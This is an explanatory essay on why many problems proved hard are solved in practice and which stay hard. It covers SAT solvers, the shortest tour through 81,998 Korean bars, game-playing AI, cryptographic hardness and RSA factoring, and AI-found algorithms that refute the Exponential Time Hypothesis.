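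Some equilibria are also awkward to play. *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) constructs games whose only equilibrium needs probabilities with exponentially large denominators, even though every payoff is 0 or 1. In a small example, each player has eight actions. One player chooses evenly among them, while the other must use probabilities such as 3/34 and 9/34, which few people would arrive at by habit or instinct.

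On this second reading, a planner should predict opponents from how they actually behave. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of someone who usually chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, while random play wins and loses equally often.

The second reading is more convincing for most opponents. A player who can't compute an equilibrium must choose moves some other way, and a planner may be able to learn that method. If the opponents have reached an equilibrium through custom or long experience, the planner can observe it without computing it.

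Learning another player's strategy can take little evidence. Suppose a planner initially gives the opponent's true strategy a one-in-a-million probability. The planner then assigns any sequence of moves at least a millionth of the probability that the true strategy gives it. However long the game lasts, the planner's total prediction loss exceeds that of someone who knew the strategy by at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. This is the same as the loss from guessing 20 fair coin flips that the better-informed forecaster already knew.

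This bound needs a grain of truth on only one side, so the opponent doesn't have to be able to understand the planner. Nachbar's theorem concerns two players who are both trying to learn and respond, whereas a planner with far more computing power than its opponent might consider every strategy the opponent could use. The planner must still carry out the calculation, however, and wars and other rare events may provide too few past moves to learn from. Opponents may also change their habits when someone exploits them, just as someone who always plays paper will lose every round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors.

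An opponent who randomises well leaves no habits to exploit, and randomising well can be easy in two-player zero-sum games. For example, the defender of the two depots can roll a die and guard the large one on any number from 1 to 4.

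## Why are many problems proved hard solved in practice?

The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. Yet in 2025 a team found the shortest walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no shorter one exists. The hardness theorems guarantee at most that some inputs are hard, so this result doesn't contradict them. Real inputs are often easier, for several reasons. A planner can't count on all of these reasons, because some don't apply when a problem is new or when an opponent chooses it.

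### How a program learns from a dead end

SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete. Yet programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware checking, software analysis and planning, often with millions of variables (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026, *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*). They work so well that programmers now translate many other problems into SAT to solve them (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*). For example, a planner can turn the question "Is there a plan of at most 20 steps?" into a formula with a variable for each fact and each action at each step.

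Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a solver has to make all five of these clauses true:

1. a or b
2. not c or d
3. not a or not d or e
4. not d or f
5. not e or not f

The solver starts by guessing that a is true. Such a guess is called a decision. It forces nothing else, and neither does the next decision, that b is true. The solver then decides that c is true. Clause 2 now requires d to be true, so the solver sets it, a step called propagation. Clause 3 then forces e to be true, and clause 4 forces f to be true. But clause 5 doesn't allow both to be true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

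A clause-learning solver finds the cause of the conflict before undoing any guesses, whereas a simple search would just reverse the last one. Here, e was true because a and d were, and f was true because d was, so no solution can have both a and d true. The solver adds the learned clause "not a or not d" to the formula, then undoes its guesses about b and c but keeps its guess about a. The learned clause immediately makes d false, clause 2 makes c false, and setting e to false completes a solution.

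The guess about b had nothing to do with the conflict. In a large formula, the solver might make 20 irrelevant guesses between a and c, and a search without learning could hit the same conflict in each of their roughly one million combinations. The learned clause prevents all of these repeats. If a formula has no solution, the solver eventually derives a contradiction that depends on no guesses, and its list of learned clauses is a proof that another program can check.

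Solvers compete every year on formulas that the organisers choose to be challenging. In 2025 the best single-processor solver solved 327 of 400 within 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2026 winner solved 276 from a new set (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026). *GraphBench* (2025) lists the sizes of 31,024 competition formulas, which average about 69,000 variables, with nearly 26 million in the largest.

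### What makes a large formula easy

A blind search through a million variables would take far too long, so the solvers must be exploiting some structure in the formulas. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure in a standard chip-design task, which is to check whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within K steps. The formula for this check contains K copies of the circuit's update rule, each linked to the next.

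Zhang and colleagues generated formulas for 766 such industrial problems, for every K from 1 to 100, and timed CaDiCaL, a leading solver, on them with some optional features turned off. The time grew roughly in proportion to K for 333 of the problems and like a higher-degree polynomial for 268. For 148, about a fifth of the total, it grew exponentially, as theorists expect in the worst case. The other 17 fitted no clear pattern.

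When a problem is easy, the solver seems to work along the chain of copies. It analyses a few of them, learns a short list of clauses that summarises what they allow, and rarely needs to return to them. Singh and colleagues call a sequence of these summaries a proofdoor. They prove that if the summaries are small and meet some further conditions, the formula has a short proof that an idealised solver can find quickly. Zhang and colleagues found small proofdoors in the problems whose solving time grew linearly, and proofdoors that grew exponentially in those whose solving time did too. Earlier explanations, such as the ratio of clauses to variables or how far a formula splits into loosely connected clusters, didn't separate the two groups.

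Scrambling the easy formulas made the solver choose a worse order for its guesses. The summaries grew and the solver slowed down, so these formulas were easy partly because of how they were arranged.

This is probably the best explanation so far, but it is incomplete. The idealised solver makes better guesses than any real solver can guarantee, and deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is itself NP-hard. Singh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a family of formulas has short proofs, so no complete test for which problems are easy can exist.

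### Proving that a tour is the shortest

The number of possible tours of the Korean bars is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The team used linear programming to calculate a length that no tour can be shorter than, so they didn't have to check every tour.

The program gives every link between two stops a number from 0 to 1, fractions included, where 1 means the tour uses the link. The numbers at each stop must add up to 2, one for arriving and one for leaving. Suppose six stops form two small triangles far apart. The shortest solution then goes round each triangle separately, which is not a tour. So the program adds a rule that the numbers on the links between the first triangle and the other stops must add up to at least 2. This rule excludes the two separate loops but allows every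 real tour.

Each new rule can only raise the minimum length. If the minimum reaches the length of a known tour, that tour must be the shortest. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a link and considers the tours that use it separately from the tours that don't.

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the data in December 2024 and found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within about an hour. The next day he found one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking. Proving that this was the shortest took the team until March 2025 and about 44 years of processor time. The tour from the first hour was already within 0.1% of the best, so nearly all the work went into closing that gap and proving that no shorter tour existed.

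Few planners need that certainty. For problems too large to solve exactly, the same method still shows how far an answer could be from the best one. The University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* presents a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest. Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists one of the largest tours that the team has proved optimal, which visits 119,614 stars.

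Many practical problems are also small enough to solve exactly. The team's software, with its default settings, found the best tour of 2,141 stops in the city of Daejeon, and a delivery van makes far fewer stops in a day. An exponential-time algorithm can be practical for problems of moderate size if its running time grows slowly. One that takes 1.02^n steps needs about 400 million steps when n is 1,000, but about 10^86 when n is 10,000.

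### Proteins that have to fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, the chain lies on a three-dimensional grid, each amino acid either repels or attracts water, and the best fold puts as many of the water-repelling ones as possible next to one another. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard.

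In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins in a blind test with a typical backbone error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. It has since predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. In human proteins, 58% of the amino acids have confident predictions, and many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's fold using data from other proteins, rather than searching for the best fold of an arbitrary chain. DeepMind trained it on the known structures of well over 100,000 proteins. AlphaFold also compares each new protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably in contact. AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

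Evolution has also removed most of the hard cases. Proofs that protein folding is NP-hard use chains designed so that finding the best fold means solving a difficult puzzle. A real chain of that kind would face the same difficulty and would probably get stuck in some other shape. Cells need proteins that fold reliably, often within seconds, so natural selection favours chains that fold easily. AlphaFold's success is therefore little evidence that a computer could find the best fold of an arbitrary chain.

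### Training once for many decisions

Chess and Go are EXPTIME-complete when generalized to boards of any size, but players need only good moves on one board size. A program can practise on that board in advance and use what it learns in every later game. *AlphaZero* did this by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours of training. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, so the program needs to search only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play.

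Hidden information makes a game harder to solve, because a good move depends on what the opponent might hold and believe. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program used 900 years of processor time to compute a strategy for about 14 trillion distinct situations. An opponent who knew the strategy could win only about a thousandth of the basic bet per hand on average, too little to detect in a lifetime of play.

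In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em poker, although it had no guarantee against losses. Equilibria of games like this are hard to compute, and playing one wouldn't provide that guarantee anyway.

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, so there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented a much stronger program, Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history,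 with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, even though only Niemeijer could adapt to his opponent between games.

Ataraxos considers only likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, out of 10^33 possible ones. A neural network trained on games the program played against itself generates these arrangements. The program plays out its candidate moves against them and favours the moves that do best. Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Planning for a team whose members have separate observations is NEXP-complete in general, but setting a record doesn't require the best possible strategy.

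These programs need an enormous number of practice games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game, trained with a simulator that produces over 40 million frames per second. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Because training takes so many games, Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for decisions that a fast, accurate simulator can reproduce. Nobody has such a simulator for a war or an election. If the simulated process is also computationally irreducible, every practice run has to go through all the steps of that process.

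### Planning with general-purpose models

Language models had long done badly at the STRIPS-style planning problems that specialised programs called classical planners solve well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested both on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. Any valid plan counted as a solution. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the best classical planner solved 234, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 and its older GPT-3.5 solved none.

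To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the problems with a random string. Gemini's score fell only to 231, but GPT-5's fell to 152. Gemini still recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, so its training may have helped it with those. On the other four, it did almost as well as before.

For block stacking, Gemini often used a simple method much like a human planner's, putting all the blocks on the table before building the towers. The models were weaker at Sokoban, a PSPACE-complete puzzle about pushing boxes in which a wrong push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while the best classical planner solved 22. Classical planners are also still far better at finding the shortest plan, and they use a tiny fraction of the computing power.

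### When hard inputs are rare

A theorem explains why the simplex method does better in practice than in the worst case. The method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, solves linear programs like the ones in the Korean tour. The conditions in a linear program enclose a many-sided solid, and if there is a best solution, one lies at a corner. The method moves from corner to corner, improving the solution until no neighbouring corner is better. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a slightly distorted n-dimensional cube on which a standard version of the method visits all 2^n corners. On practical problems, though, the number of steps is usually only a few times the number of conditions.

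An average over random inputs wouldn't explain this, because practical problems don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, therefore combined the worst case with the average case. They let an adversary choose the worst possible input x, add a small random error to every number in it, and average the running time over those errors. The smoothed complexity is

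C(n, σ) = max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where n is the size of the input, T is the number of steps, g is a set of random numbers from a bell curve, E is the average over g, and σ sets the size of the errors relative to the numbers in x. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, C is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ. Inputs like Klee and Minty's cube are therefore isolated. A small random change to one of them almost always produces an easy input.

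The version they analysed follows the outline of the solid's two-dimensional shadow, so it takes no more steps than the shadow has corners. The random errors make neighbouring sides of the outline unlikely to meet at an almost straight angle. The outline turns through 360 degrees in total, so if the turns are typically not too small, there can't be very many corners.

The theorem suits problems whose numbers come from imprecise measurements. It fits less well when many of the numbers are exactly zero, as they often are in practice, because random errors would make those zeros nonzero. Linear programming is also in P, so the theorem explains why one algorithm works well in practice rather than why a hard problem can be solved.

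René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed in 2004 how far the idea extends to NP-hard problems. Choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit becomes easy, in this smoothed sense, when the values or weights contain random errors. The travelling salesman problem doesn't become easy in this sense unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, so smoothed analysis can't explain the exact solution of the Korean tour.

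### Where the successes stop

Chess and Go are still unsolved. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw, but chess players have complete tables only for positions with up to seven pieces.

A superhuman program can also have serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged a large ring of stones, but it played poorly against ordinary opponents. Hard positions may be rare in normal play, but an opponent can look for them.

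SAT solvers can fail on small formulas too. One well-known formula, with only 156 variables, states that 13 pigeons can fit into 12 holes with at most one in each. A person can see at once that this is false. But solvers derive each new clause from earlier ones by a simple rule called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Solvers can avoid this problem by using the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that checks for such symmetries before starting its search. It won that year's contest for parallel solvers.

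Learning from experience has helped less with SAT than with games. *SAT-ACT* (2026) trained a neural network to guide CaDiCaL's guesses and tested it on 1,200 formulas from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 competitions. The guided version solved 21 formulas that the ordinary one couldn't, but failed on 16 that the ordinary one solved. Neither version solved 411 of the formulas. Some of those may have structure that nobody has noticed yet, and others may have none that any solver could use.

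## Which problems stay hard for every method tried?

Hardness theorems usually guarantee only that some difficult inputs exist. The best evidence that such inputs need not be contrived or rare in practice comes from cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on average. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers protect the connection with freshly drawn random numbers, and an eavesdropper who could solve even a small share of the resulting problems could read a great deal of traffic.

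### Hardness made on purpose

The basic ingredient is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but any polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. "Negligible" means that the chance eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c, where n is the length of x. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

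A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in a 1999 paper that such generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a string passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient program can predict its next bit. One direction is easy, because a program that predicts bits better than chance is itself a test. For the other direction, suppose a test outputs "generated" 10 percentage points more often on 1,000 bits from a generator than on 1,000 coin flips.

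1. Consider strings whose first k bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin flips. Raising k from 0 to 1,000 turns pure coin flips into pure generator output.
2. The 10 points build up over 1,000 changes. For some k, replacing one coin flip with a generated bit must therefore add at least 0.01 points.
3. To predict that bit from the earlier ones, put a random guess in its place, fill the remaining places with coin flips and run the test.
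4. Keep the guess if the test outputs "generated", and reverse it otherwise. The result is right at least 50.01% of the time.

A true pseudorandom generator doesn't allow even this small advantage once its seed is long enough. Any polynomial-time forecaster who lacks the seed then fails to predict its output for almost every seed. The obstacle is mostly computation rather than missing data. A few hundred bits of output are normally enough to determine a 128-bit seed, but finding it by trial and error would take up to 2^128 attempts.

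### How far away is a 2,048-bit key?

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a public number into its two secret primes. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports a record factorization of an 829-bit number, which took about 2,700 core-years.

Eric Lu of the software company Cognition broke that record on September 3, 2026, by factoring an 862-bit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says that Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped Lu, but Scientific American reported that he had apparently used no AI. The next record clearly involved AI. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of an 896-bit number and says that he found them with Anthropic's Claude on September 19. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted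 existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

These records came from better engineering of a known method, the number field sieve. Its cost grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which is faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but much slower than a full exponential.

| Length of N | Exponent in the formula | Cost relative to 896 bits |
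|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 54.8 | 0.15 |
| 896 bits | 56.7 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 60.1 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 81.0 | 35 billion |

At the speed of Weis's run, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. This is a rough estimate because the formula leaves out smaller terms. Old 1,024-bit keys are within reach of a large organisation, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two further savings in attacking them.

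The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a better method. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers did it in 1994 in about eight months, largely because mathematicians had invented faster methods. A large quantum computer would make factoring much faster still, because Shor's algorithm runs in polynomial time. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) reports that the largest number anyone has factored that way is 21, and cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits would be enough to break RSA-2048.

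### Weaknesses found in late 2026

Many systems use elliptic curves instead of RSA because the keys are much shorter. An attacker must find how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself, given the starting point and the result. On a typical 256-bit curve, the best published method takes about 2^128 steps.

A better method may now exist. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to replace older encryption faster. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not publish their methods.

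Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, because the NSA singled them out but not RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since the agency's earlier guidance already preferred RSA and a larger curve. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he trusts that the most common 256-bit curve is broken, meaning weaker than designed. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, records that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, warned about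 both RSA and elliptic curves.

The main replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The current standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but can also help an attacker. In November 2026 Anthropic found a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that using the algorithm against the standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them.

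### The cipher that looked random

In 1985 Wolfram proposed using Rule 30 as a cipher. The secret key is the starting row of a ring of cells. The sender runs the automaton, records the colour of one cell at every step and XORs this random-looking sequence with the message. The receiver uses the same key to regenerate the sequence and undo the XOR.

Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach broke this use of the rule in 1991. An attacker who knows part of the message can XOR it with the encrypted version to recover the recorded column. Rule 30 also runs sideways, so that column and the one to its right determine the cells to the left, all the way round the ring. The attacker therefore needs only the column to the right, and can find it by guessing the starting cells on that side and running the rule forward. Many wrong guesses still produce the correct column, because a black cell's next colour doesn't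 depend on its right-hand neighbour, so differences between guesses often disappear.

The attack, run on small computers, worked for keys of 300 to 500 bits. Trying every 300-bit key would take about 10^90 runs. Meier and Staffelbach concluded that a secure version would need about 1,000 bits.

The attack recovers a hidden starting row but doesn't speed up the calculation of Rule 30's future from a known starting row. A process can therefore be irreducible and still make a poor cipher, and merely appearing irreducible is even weaker evidence of security.

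### Random formulas

Cryptographic problems are designed to be hard, but random 3-SAT formulas can be hard without being designed that way. Each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. A formula's difficulty depends mostly on the number of clauses per variable.

Each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. Large random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one at a lower ratio, which calculations from statistical physics put at about 4.27. The average is still above 1 at that ratio because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

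In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that a standard search program took longest near the threshold. The program soon found a solution when there were few clauses, and soon ran into contradictions when there were many. Near the threshold, it had to explore many partial assignments that led to a contradiction only after it had set many variables.

Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold, almost every random formula needs an exponentially long resolution proof to show that it has no solution. Clause-learning SAT solvers build resolution proofs, so they cannot handle such formulas once the number of variables is large. The theorem doesn't cover methods that don't rely on resolution.

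In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, which estimates how strongly the clauses constrain each variable and fixes the most constrained variables first. It solved formulas with a million variables at ratios of about 4.2, below the threshold, where earlier programs had failed on much smaller formulas.

### Why whole families of algorithms stall

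Random problems often have good solutions that no known fast method finds. Suppose people at a huge gathering know one another at random, with d acquaintances each on average, and the host wants the largest group of mutual strangers. When d is large, that group makes up a fraction of about (2 ln d)/d of the guests. Simple fast methods find groups half that size, and nobody knows a fast method that does substantially better.

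David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan offered an explanation in 2014, now called the overlap gap property. Any two groups close to the maximum size share either many members or few, never an intermediate number. This prevents stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when their input does, from finding such groups. If the acquaintances are redrawn a few at a time until none of the original ones remain, and a stable algorithm is rerun after each change, the group it finds must change gradually from full overlap with the first group to very little. It would have to pass through intermediate overlaps, which the property rules out for near-maximum groups across the whole series of networks. Later proofs compared many groups at once and showed that stable algorithms also fail to find smaller groups, down to roughly half the maximum size.

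The argument covers many local search and message-passing methods, but not all fast methods. Random systems of XOR equations can have the same gap, yet Gaussian elimination, the school method of removing one variable at a time, solves them quickly. The argument doesn't cover Gaussian elimination because the method isn't stable, meaning that changing one equation can change the whole solution. In 2024 Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm proved that the problem of finding the shortest route between two points in certain random networks also has the gap, although it is easy to solve. The gap therefore explains why some methods stall, but it doesn't prove that every fast method will.

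### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that would be consistent with what theorists had proved.

| World | What is hard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing in NP, because P = NP or something close to it holds | Computers find any solution they can quickly check |
| Heuristica | Only rare inputs, which take about as long to find as to solve | Nearly every problem that arises is easy |
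| Pessiland | Typical inputs of some problems, but one-way functions don't exist | Many problems are hard, and cryptography gains nothing from it |
| Minicrypt | Reversing one-way functions | People who share a secret key can communicate privately |
| Cryptomania | Breaking public-key encryption as well | Strangers can communicate privately |

Experience with ciphers is strong evidence that we don't live in Heuristica, a hypothetical world where only contrived cases are hard, though nobody has ruled it out. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues found an attack on the full version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, but it was only about four times faster than trying every 128-bit key. Even if every public-key method were broken, we could still live in Minicrypt, where typical instances of some problems are hard.

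Ruling out Heuristica would show that some sources produce problems that are typically hard, but not that the problems planners face come from such a source.

### Importing hardness into a contest

Much of what happens in markets, wars and politics follows habits, budgets and geography, and nobody designed them to be computationally hard. But people in them can use encryption to add hard problems with little computation. Moving from a 1,024-bit to a 2,048-bit RSA key multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion, according to the formula for the number field sieve, while the owner's work grows only about eightfold.

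Similarly, a commander can use a pseudorandom generator with a secret key to choose which of four roads a convoy takes each day. By Yao's theorem, an enemy who has seen every earlier choice still can't guess the next one with a success rate noticeably above 25%. Dice would give the same protection, even against an enemy with unlimited computing power, but a shared key lets an escort starting from another base work out the same road without exchanging any messages.

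This protection covers only what the key controls. An opponent may bribe a clerk, break into a phone or steal the key, none of which requires solving a hard problem. Encryption may also protect a message for only a limited time. SMBlog notes that adversaries can record traffic now and decrypt it decades later, while the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Many actions can't stay hidden, since a company has to show customers its prices and a government has to publish its laws. Even if the enemy can't predict which of the four roads the convoy will take, it can wait at the bridge if all four lead there.

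## Do the hardness assumptions still stand after 2026?

Theorists have proved that a few problems are intractable, including generalised chess and planning for two agents with separate observations. For most others, including SAT and the travelling salesman problem, the claim that they are intractable depends on an unproved assumption. In October 2026, AI models refuted two of the most widely used assumptions of this kind.

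### Four assumptions

P ≠ NP is the weakest of the main assumptions. It rules out a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, but it would still hold if some method could solve n-variable instances in 2^(√n) steps. For 400 variables, that is about a million steps, compared with 2^400 assignments for a blind search. Theorists made stronger assumptions to reach sharper conclusions. In the table, L is the length of the formula, and k-SAT is SAT with at most k literals in each clause.

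| Assumption | What it rules out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Solving 3-SAT in polynomial time | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), 1990 | Solving SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0 | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 1999 | Solving 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0 | Refuted |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | Solving k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps for every k, for any fixed ε above 0 | Refuted |

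Each assumption implies the ones above it. Refuting ETH therefore refuted SETH as well, but left SH and P ≠ NP open.

ETH was popular because so much followed from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding k people in a crowd of n who all know one another. Trying every group of k takes about n^k steps, and ETH implied that no method could reduce that exponent to a vanishing fraction of k. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true, but ETH can no longer justify them.

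### How the new algorithm works

OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, 2026. For every fixed k, its algorithm solves k-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in about

2^(n log log n/√log n)

steps, ignoring polynomial factors and a constant in the exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a similar result, where o(n) means a quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, though OpenAI's Lean version gives a slightly weaker bound. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

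The method is easiest to understand in Anthropic's version, which Majdoddin (2026) analyses in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. This version turns the counting problem into one enormous sum over K tables, where every pair of tables shares a string of bits. Roughly speaking, each table covers a group of clauses, and the bits shared by two tables represent variables that appear in both groups. A table's entry is 1 if its bits make its clauses true and 0 otherwise. The product of all K entries is 1 only when the whole formula is true, so summing the products over every setting of the bits gives the number of solutions.

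With three tables, this sum amounts to multiplying three matrices, a task for which mathematicians have known since 1969 that the obvious method isn't the fastest. For more tables, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes a batch of the tests that check whether two tables agree on their shared bits, and rewrites the batch as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. The rewriting is exact.
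2. It evaluates each term by combining the tables in whatever order is cheapest for that term.
3. It merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the merged problem, which has fewer tables.

Each extra level of merging squares the number of tables the algorithm can handle and divides the exponent per shared bit by a constant, about √2 in the best version. Two squarings therefore halve the exponent, so it falls to half its four-table value at 256 tables, a quarter at about four billion, and an eighth at 2^128.

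The exponent shrinks like 1/√log K. There can't be more groups than clauses, so the saving is about √log n for formulas with few clauses per variable. The extra factor of log log n comes from breaking a general formula into formulas of this kind.

### Below n, but barely

Refuting ETH requires a smaller reduction in the exponent than refuting SH. For ETH, the exponent only has to become a vanishing fraction of n. The new algorithm's exponent does, because the ratio of √log n to log log n grows without bound. To refute SH, an algorithm would have to divide the exponent by some fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Every such power eventually outgrows √log n, so the new algorithm falls far short of refuting SH.

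The next table shows what share of the exponent n would remain in each case, using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant.

| Number of variables n | New algorithm: log log n/√log n | An algorithm with exponent n^0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 | about 10^−30 |

The constant makes the new algorithm much worse than the middle column suggests. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. A simpler version in the main text does the same below 2^(10^10) variables. The largest formulas in SAT competitions have fewer than 2^25 variables.

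Majdoddin asked the more demanding question of when Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best known methods. For counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas with as many clauses as variables, he lowered this crossover point from about 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, his estimate fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion).

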